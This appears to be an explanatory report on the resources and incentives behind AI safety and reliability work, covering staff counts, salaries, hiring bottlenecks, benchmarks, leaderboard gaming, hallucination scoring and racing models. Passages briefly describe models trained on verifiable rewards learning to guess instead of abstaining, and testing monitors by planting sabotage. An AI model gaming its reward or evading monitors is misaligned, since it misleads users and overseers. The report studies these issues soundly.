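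Olson called the count a rough estimate, and it is unclear from the secondhand accounts who was counted. A narrow definition would include only researchers who study how to control advanced AI. A wider one might add engineers who build filters against misuse, staff who investigate abuse and people who test each product before release. The wider definition fits reliability and oversight work better, though it would still leave out an ordinary software engineer who spends half the week writing regression tests.

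A September 2025 tally of the wider field puts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other nontechnical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It includes 15 technical staff and ten governance staff at OpenAI. Olson's figure for the same company six months later was about eight times as high. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in between, but most of the difference must come from who was counted as safety staff.

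The tally covers people at organizations known for AI safety, so it misses most academics and anyone who does the work under another name. Most of the recent conference papers on safety had no connection to a known safety organization, which suggests that this group is large. The tally also overcounts in places. It lists one organization twice, with ten people and then 40, and it counts 25 people at a Cambridge research center, although someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them fitted the description. The undercounting is probably much larger than the overcounting.

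The tally assigns each technical organization a main subject, which gives a rough picture of what its staff work on. Organizations focused on interpretability have 122 people, and those focused on evaluations have 100, half of whom are at AISI. Those that specialize in control or in monitoring models' written reasoning have only 15 in total. Conference papers follow the same pattern, with hundreds on interpretability and very few on monitoring and control. However, the big companies do much of their monitoring work internally, and the tally counts all 40 of Anthropic's technical staff under interpretability.

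By the tally's estimates, AISI employs 75 people across its technical and governance work, the European Union's AI Office employs 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs ten. These 135 government employees make up about 12% of the field as the tally defines it.

### Salaries

Salaries may be the fairest way to compare safety with capability research, because they exclude spending on chips, but companies don't publish them by type of work. Epoch AI could not even separate Anthropic's total staff costs from its other expenses. Epoch's figures for 2025 start from a projection, reported by The Information, that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue. That implies $9.7 billion of spending, about 70% of it on compute.

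Job advertisements allow a rough guess at staff costs. OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). If all 373 people in Olson's count earned that much, their base pay would total $110 million to $166 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute every day or day and a half. Stock awards would raise the staff costs, perhaps by a lot, but they would have to be enormous to bring those costs close to Anthropic's compute spending.

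That comparison mostly reflects the fact that chips cost more than people, which is also true in capability research. If safety staff earn about as much as their colleagues, safety's share of the payroll at the four companies is about the same as its share of the staff, 3.4%. But many employees work in sales, legal or finance. If only a quarter of the 11,000 employees did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety would account for nearly 14% of research salaries.

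| Basis of comparison | Amount for everything else per unit for safety |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending | 560 to 1,000 |
| The wiki's $100 billion of capability investment | 80 to 143 |
| All other staff at four companies | about 28 |
| Other research compute at Anthropic | about 16 |
| Other research staff at four companies, if a quarter of employees do research | about 6 |

The gap between capability and safety is about a hundred times larger in the top row of the table than in the bottom row. The upper rows are useful for judging whether safety gets a small share of the resources invested in AI, and the lower rows are better for judging how a company divides its researchers' time and equipment. Every row supports the second premise, that safety work gets less than capability work, but the top row relies on a doubtful estimate of safety spending and the bottom row on an assumption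 about the number of researchers.

### What companies are hiring for

Public job postings give a more recent view of companies' priorities. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
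| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The main contrast in the job listings is between sales and research of every kind, including capability research. Both companies were advertising far more jobs in sales than in research. Denain and Hutcheson note that OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of its list. That implies about 700 openings in all, with roughly 50 in research and 120 in helping customers adopt AI.

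Some of those 120 jobs probably involve reliability. They have titles such as "forward deployed engineer" and "solutions architect", and the work is fitting AI into a customer's existing systems. An engineer who does this well has to decide what the agent may access or change, test it on the customer's real cases and find out why it fails. PocketOS could have benefited from such an engineer. But a solutions architect may spend most of the week giving demonstrations to potential buyers, so the job titles alone don't show how much of this growth counts as reliability work.

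Postings also describe the jobs a company wants to fill, which may differ from the staff it has. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A safety team that hires through personal contacts would barely appear in the postings. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of both companies' postings, according to its page *Leading AI companies*, so researchers could track safety openings over time using a fixed definition of a safety job.

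Axios reports that the companies are looking to strengthen their safety teams as models become more powerful, and the salary for the OpenAI job does not suggest low regard for the work. Outside the big developers, some businesses make money from this work, including Gray Swan and the interpretability company Goodfire. The 2025 tally lists 29 people at Goodfire, almost as many as at METR. Companies will pay for tests and monitors that protect their own products, but work that mainly protects other people has fewer buyers and depends more on foundations and governments.

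### Too many applicants and too few supervisors

AI safety employers often report that they have the money to hire but can't find suitable people, even though applicants are plentiful. This suggests that a lack of money is not the main obstacle. Many of the fellowships that train newcomers accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, by one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete such programs in 2026, about twice the number of people in the whole field according to the 2025 tally.

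The low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus, because people apply to several programs at once. Some fellowships accept fewer fellows than they have room for. Their organizers apparently either see too few candidates who meet their standards or lack the time to find them among thousands of applications.

MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what was holding the field back. The main answer was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. The interviews describe how this turns plentiful applicants into a shortage of staff:

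- A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers.
- Organizations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and can choose their own research problems.
- Few applicants have that experience, and it is hard to get without a job in the field.
- Since a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, managers rely on recommendations from people they trust, which favors candidates who already have connections.

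Grants can quickly add junior researchers, but not supervisors with ten years' experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which collects openings directly from safety organizations' hiring systems, provides limited support for this. Only 11 of its 69 roles state a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum among those is four years.

MATS Research has an interest in the answer, since its fellowship supplies the kind of vetted candidates managers say they want. It describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Not every interviewee blamed a lack of supervisors. At some larger organizations, internal headcount limits prevented teams from hiring, even though they clearly had room to supervise more people.

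AI may be worsening the shortage of senior people. Interviewees said that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Within two to five years, the interviewees expect less demand for junior technical work and more for judgment about which problems to pursue. If they are right, there will be fewer junior jobs where people can gain experience, while experience becomes more valuable.

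Foundations also have trouble hiring. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and employers often fill these jobs with junior staff because experienced candidates are hard to find. A donor who doubled the money available would still need people able to judge the proposals.

Interviewees at the leading AI companies distinguished safety research, which explores new methods, from implementation, which puts those methods into products. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often must do it without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Implementation requires years of experience with large software systems, and according to MATS Research, nobody can study it outside the companies. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, so a fellowship graduate has little chance of getting one.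 Each engineer who moves into this work leaves another job at the company, often one that would have produced a new feature.

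## How benchmarks steer research towards capability

Safeguards are harder to demonstrate than new features because they often succeed when nothing goes wrong. In AI, benchmarks widen this difference. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to decide which system is better. If benchmarks register capability gains more easily than reliability gains, they can lead researchers to put more effort into capability even when everyone involved thinks reliability matters.

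### From speech contests to leaderboards

AI benchmarking began partly as a way for a funder to oversee researchers. From the 1960s to the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few leading laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes program managers who lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous researchers looked when presenting it. Researchers demonstrated their programs on "toy problems", such as moving simulated blocks, but the methods often failed on anything larger. By the late 1980s much of this funding had ended.

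In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in which teams would build systems to transcribe speech and DARPA would score them on recordings the teams had not seen. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from BBN Technologies. The statistical model won narrowly, and a year later, with five more teams invited, it won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. The contests settled it using a crude measure, the share of words each system got right.

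The format spread to machine translation, document search and face recognition. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. *More than Marketing?* (2024) points out that clear goals also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) summed up DARPA's attitude after 2001 as "show me the metrics".

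The most famous contest used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older one, and it ran on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson find that research on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013 while work on other methods stagnated.

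### What a single score leaves out

Koch and Peterson argue that the field narrowed its idea of progress to accuracy in exchange for this speed. Early machine learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of training data, so readers could see how efficiently a method learned. Tables of accuracy scores, with the best in bold, largely replaced them. A record score became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences, and the safest way to get one was to slightly improve the leading method. Researchers moved from methods whose reasoning a person can follow, such as decision trees, to large neural networks, whose reasoning is much harder to inspect.

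That last change bears directly on oversight. The rest of the argument is only indirect evidence about reliability, because Koch and Peterson measured a shift from many methods to one, and their history ends in 2021. They also acknowledge that narrow, benchmark-driven work on commercial tasks brought the field closer to general AI than decades of freer exploration had.

Raji and colleagues make a different criticism, that benchmarks often don't measure what people think they measure. GLUE, a widely used test of "general language understanding", drew its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and the choice depended partly on licensing and file format. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A high score on either test is weak evidence of how a system will cope with conditions the test leaves out.

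Even an accurate score may leave out what users need to know. Raji and colleagues cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. The alternatives they recommend include audits, error analysis and targeted test suites. These show how a system fails, which is useful to an operator but harder to turn into a ranking.

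The best defense of benchmarks is that their rankings have held up well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the main ImageNet-era designs finished in the same order when researchers trained them on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over. Benchmarks of this kind therefore give researchers the ranking they mainly need when deciding what to build next, but they are a poor way to predict how often a design will fail, which operators need to know.

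### Why rare failures cost more to measure

Suppose a model answers n independent questions and gets a share p of them right. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 questions and a score of 50%, this comes to 3.1 percentage points, which is precise enough for most comparisons between models.

Showing that failures are rare takes more runs. A system that fails with probability f on each run gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, testers need enough clean runs that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of matching them:

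0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

| What testers want to establish | Approximate runs |
|---|---|
| A score near 50%, to within 3 points | 1,000 |
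| Failures rarer than 1 in 100 | 300, all clean |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, all clean |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, all clean |
| A new version fails once in 2,000 runs, the old one once in 1,000 | 47,000 for each version |

(The last row assumes that testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.)

Current agent tests are much smaller than this. AutomationBench-AA, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 657 office tasks, which each model attempts once. If a model broke no rules, that would show only that its violations are rarer than about 1 in 220 tasks. Repeating the tasks would help less than the formula implies, because running 100 tasks 30 times each produces 3,000 runs but covers only 100 situations.

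Other parts of reliability are easier to measure. A tester can estimate consistency from a handful of repeated runs, and calibration from a single run per question if the model outputs a confidence level with each answer. Rare, severe failures like PocketOS's deleted database are harder to measure. Testers can search for them deliberately, as they do with jailbreaks, but finding one shows only that it can happen, not how often it will.

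Oversight is even harder to score, because someone has to know whether the overseer was right. Researchers can plant sabotage in a program and count how often a monitor catches it, but real sabotage may look different. When a model's work is too difficult for people to check, there may be no known correct answer to score the overseer against.

Using another AI model as the judge is of limited help, because judges tend to favor their own answers and statistical corrections need some answers that people have checked. According to the Max Planck essay, when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would, so a team with 1,000 such answers could get at most the precision of 2,000.

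### Rewarding one of two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the effects of this kind of imbalance in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. Let t₁ and t₂ be the effort on each. The employer pays a bonus α for each unit of t₁. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), but the worker would do some of both tasks without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make

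αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of measured effort costs the worker exactly α, and one more unit of unmeasured effort costs nothing. Raising the bonus then changes the unmeasured effort by

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²),

where the subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost. The denominator is positive whenever the worker has a single best choice. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, meaning that work on one makes work on the other more burdensome. In that case a larger bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

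For example, take a researcher with the cost C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂), measured in hours a week:

| Bonus for benchmark gains (α) | Hours on the benchmark | Hours on checking for failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A larger bonus for the score makes the researcher work harder and raises the score, but checking disappears. If checking matters enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to help explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Another remedy is to give the two tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort from the other.

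The model assumes that tasks compete with each other, which is truer in some parts of AI than in others. Tasks clearly compete for a researcher's time. They compete less within a company, which can hire a separate reliability team, as the leading developers have done. But the two teams still compete for chips and senior supervisors. Sometimes work on one task helps the other. For example, a coding agent that breaks less of the surrounding software will also complete more of its assignments.

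The assumption that only capability work is measurable holds well for rare failures and for oversight of work that people can't check, but less well for consistency or jailbreak resistance. The main argument for building reliability benchmarks is that better measurement lets employers reward both capability and reliability work.

The model also assumes that rewards depend only on the measured task. This seems too simple a picture of academia, because reliability topics showed no clear disadvantage in ICLR's acceptance rates, and safety papers average more citations than AI papers in general. Safety's share of conference papers rose while benchmarks were no less prominent, so growing rewards for safety work, or growing interest in it, must have outweighed any pull from benchmarks.

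Finally, the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model can lower the bonus. No one can do that for AI as a whole, because customers, investors and reviewers each decide how much weight to give a benchmark score. The model probably fits best inside a company, where a team has a release date and a target score. A manager there could apply either remedy, but outsiders have little evidence on how companies reward their teams.

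### Benchmarks as training targets

Benchmarks also affect what models learn, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts.
3. The program gives each correct attempt a reward, typically 1, and every other attempt 0.
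4. Training adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

The program in the third step does the same job as a benchmark's scoring rule. Any benchmark with automatic scoring can therefore be a template for training problems, and models can get the most training on tasks where answers are easiest to check. It is harder to design a reward for whether a summary is misleading or whether an agent should have asked permission.

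The scoring rule can also teach bad habits. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can only help. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked for this effect by comparing related models on factual questions:

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
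|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same, trained on R1's worked answers | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| A 32B model with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

Both families almost stopped declining to answer. In the Qwen family, accuracy barely changed on the questions that all the compared models of the same size attempted, so the models had mainly become more willing to guess. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate and better calibrated, which counts against the idea that this training always harms reliability. Reinforcement learning is not clearly to blame for the Qwen result either, because the model that only imitated worked answers already declined less often. That model may have learned this from R1.

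Test questions can also end up in the training data. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test, it still reached the right answer 58% of the time. It never did this on problems from a 2025 competition, so some of its MATH-500 score probably reflects memory. Tu and colleagues still consider the training method effective, but think many published gains in reasoning are overstated.

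### How companies picked their best scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions to memorize. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. If model A is rated d points above model B, A should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

Companies found another way to raise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests and found that Arena let a few developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten in early 2025. Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories.

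To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. By the formula above, a model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of the time, and the gap was within the margin of error of roughly 20 points. A company that can pick the higher score benefits from that luck. The best of 27 identical copies, each with the same margin of error, would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

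Private testing also gave companies more user requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

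Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, but they disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is easy to repeat. Their data end in April 2025 and so don't show how Arena works now. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score and cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three.

Selective reporting is worse for measuring reliability than for measuring capability. Choosing the best of 27 versions of a model resembles pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, except that the selection is among whole models instead of attempts. This can be a way to find a better model, but it hides how much results vary, which is part of what a reliability test should measure.

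### What public leaderboards rank now

Arena ranks models by users' preferences. Voters may value accuracy, but they often can't check it, and each vote compares one answer from each model, so they can't see how much a model's answers vary between runs. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general capability.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives reliability a small, explicit weight. Version 5.0.1 averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the score depends on how many tasks a model completes or how good its work is. The hallucination rate counts for 5%. Another 5% comes from AutomationBench-AA, where a task scores zero if the model breaks a rule, such as by changing a record it should have left alone. Artificial Analysis also runs a data analysis test that counts a task only if the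 model gets it right in all five attempts, but this test is not part of the index.

A weight of 5% can matter more than it seems. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions in the knowledge test, where accuracy counts for 10% of the index. If it declines to answer the rest, it earns 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for never hallucinating. If it guesses instead and gets a tenth of them right, it earns 6.4 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. Guessing lowers its score by 4.6 points, about the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the index in September.

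AutomationBench-AA uses a cruder rule. It discourages violations, but it gives a zero both to an agent that does nothing useful and to one that deletes a customer's records.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the leading models have become so close in capability that competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness in practice. Buyers may therefore push leaderboards further toward measuring these qualities.

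### Tests that penalize wrong answers

Hallucination tests are the best evidence that benchmarks can serve reliability too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, including law, health and software. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. A model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half, whereas under ordinary accuracy scoring it should always answer.

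Only four of 40 models scored above zero soon after the benchmark's launch in November 2025, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By November 2026 the top score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

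On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*, the highest accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026 to 68% in November, and the lowest hallucination rate fell from 17% to 4%. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Memorized questions don't seem to explain the gains, since models scored almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

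The best results came from different models, however. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the 4% hallucination rate, but its net score was not in the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had an 11% hallucination rate and an accuracy of about 59%.

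Scores improved after the test was introduced, but this doesn't show that the test caused the improvement. Companies already had commercial reasons to reduce false answers, and greater knowledge alone raises the net score. The timing is at least consistent with an effect. In version 4.0 of its main index, Artificial Analysis added the test and replaced three others that the best models had largely mastered, which gave companies another reason to care about the result. Researchers could check whether the test had an effect by seeing if models improved equally on hallucination tests that no leaderboard includes.

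The right penalty also depends on the use. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). Artificial Analysis sets k at 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. Wagstaff's mushroom eater, who wants 99%, would need k to be 99. With that penalty, unless the models became more cautious, they would all score below a program that always answered "I don't know".

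## How credit and competition reward visible gains

Better benchmarks would make some reliability work easier to reward, but nobody can count the databases an engineer saved from deletion by narrowing an agent's permissions. Factory managers have long had the same trouble counting the breakdowns that maintenance prevents.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how companies come to neglect work that would pay for itself. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. The two researchers carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and summarized what they saw as a set of feedback loops. A team's output is the time it spends producing multiplied by the quality of its process, such as the number of usable parts it makes per hour. When output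 falls short of the target, events tend to go like this:

1. Managers press people to work harder. Output rises at once, but only for as long as the extra effort lasts.
2. When people have no more hours to give, they take shortcuts. They skip maintenance, training or documentation and use the time to produce. Output rises again, because a neglected process takes a while to deteriorate.
3. The process gets worse and output falls.
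4. Managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for upkeep.

The loop can also run the other way, because a team that improves its process meets its targets more easily and so has more time for further improvement. But the first gains take from a few months for a simple machine to several years for product development, and output drops in the meantime.

Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and eight on upkeep, and makes one unit per hour of production. The upkeep is just enough to keep productivity steady. If the team stops the upkeep, productivity falls 5% each month.

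| Month | Weekly output with upkeep | Weekly output without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.6 |
| 6 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 12 | 32 | 22.8 |

The team that does no upkeep stays ahead in total output through the tenth month. If its manager changes jobs before then, they leave with the better record, and their successor inherits the worn-out process.

Managers who stay may still misjudge how much slack their workers had. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting improvement work. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, and so estimates three times as much slack as there was. Companies also promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to favor others like themselves.

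Some evidence from Du Pont suggests that escaping the loop saves money. Chemical plants that adopted a maintenance program based on this model cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not randomly assigned to the program, so better-run plants may have been quicker to adopt it.

In these cases, the companies were losing their own money. The credit problem can therefore cause a shortage of reliability work even when outsiders are not harmed.

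### Technical debt and data work

In machine learning, a shortcut may not cause problems until much later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to describe systems that were quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that moving fast now creates later. A team that skips tests or leaves old code in place saves time at first, but then has more work to do whenever it changes the system.

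Machine learning adds its own kinds of technical debt. Changing one input can alter how a model uses all the others, so engineers can't safely improve one part in isolation. The learning code may be at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data into and out of it. Old experimental code left in a system can be dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because such code behaved unexpectedly.

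Sculley and colleagues recommend that teams value stability, monitoring and the removal of unnecessary features as much as gains in accuracy. They also warn that others can infer little about a team's technical debt from its speed, because the full effects of the debt appear only later. The paper reports engineers' judgment and does not measure how common these problems are or how teams reward their members.

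*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews held between May and July 2020 with 53 practitioners building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, farming and loans. They worked in, or on projects in, India (23), the United States (16), and East and West African countries (14).

The researchers asked about "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes other problems downstream. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. For example, developers used clean images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models then failed on images with small specks of dust. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

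Interviewees described incentives much like those in the factories Repenning and Sterman studied. New models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little recognition. Clients expected "magic", and some developers tuned their models to look good in demonstrations.

Rewards were only part of the explanation, however. Sambasivan and colleagues linked cascades to conflicting reward systems for 32.1% of interviewees, to the unpredictability of the physical world for 54.7%, and to a lack of subject expertise for 43.4%. Many interviewees had also learned on tidy datasets in university courses, which left them unprepared for real ones. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the 92% figure isn't an estimate of how common cascades are across the industry. The study also had no comparison group of teams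 that rewarded data work well.

### Weak rewards for checking published results

Academic researchers get credit mainly for new findings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that independent replications are uncommon in AI and that researchers have little incentive to try to break published results. If so, these incentives affect safety research too, because a safety method that nobody has tried to break may give false confidence.

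In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test was also very demanding, because it could detect only checks that the researchers had arranged before publication. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations in substance. Navaie coded all ten alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

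The pilot suggests that outside checks before publication are rare, but it doesn't show why. Replication can be expensive, and for the leading companies' models it may require access that outsiders don't have.

Since safety papers are cited more on average than AI papers in general, a lack of credit can't explain the whole gap in attention. It explains a shortage of replications and regression tests better than a shortage of new interpretability methods.

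### When markets reward careful development

A company that neglects reliability should eventually lose customers to one that doesn't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when this works. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They identify three outside sources of pressure on a company that cares only about profit:

- Markets reward safety if customers can tell how safe a product is, prefer safer products and will pay more for them. A company that expects to be in business for a long time also has a reputation to protect.
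- Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, so preventing the harm saves money.
- Regulation can set a minimum standard where customers and courts exert too little pressure.

Askell and colleagues expect customer pressure, liability and regulation to be weaker for AI than in established industries. Customers can't easily judge a complex model, and even its developer may misjudge the risks. Much of the harm may fall on third parties, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

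Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, yet they don't generally race to release untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that law, regulation and customers make safety failures expensive. On this view, competition is harmful mainly when a company can gain from speed without paying for the accidents. Where customers can see the failures, competition may improve reliability, as it seems to have with hallucinations.

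The argument also assumes that arriving first brings a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore say that their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios and is not a forecast.

### A model of teams racing to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out mathematically how much safety teams would give up to win such a race. Their model has n teams:

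- Each team has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

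In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

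se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, no team benefits from reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
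| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when every team's skill is public, because the leader then chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second team. A leader far ahead can be careful and stay in front, but one with a close rival reduces safety to keep its lead. Lowering enmity (e) between teams also reduces the risk. With five teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

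Adding more teams doesn't always increase the risk. When μ is 10 and teams know only their own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only the less skilled teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when more teams compete.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates for real companies. The model leaves out customers, lawsuits and regulators, and it assumes that every reduction in safety makes a team faster. But some reliability work speeds a team up, as when good tests let programmers change code without fear of breaking it.

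In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with and without a common limit on research. The race takes 18 months without the limit and 69 months with it. The 18-month figure comes from an outside scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition in the model to match it. A more informative result is that if one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common limit.

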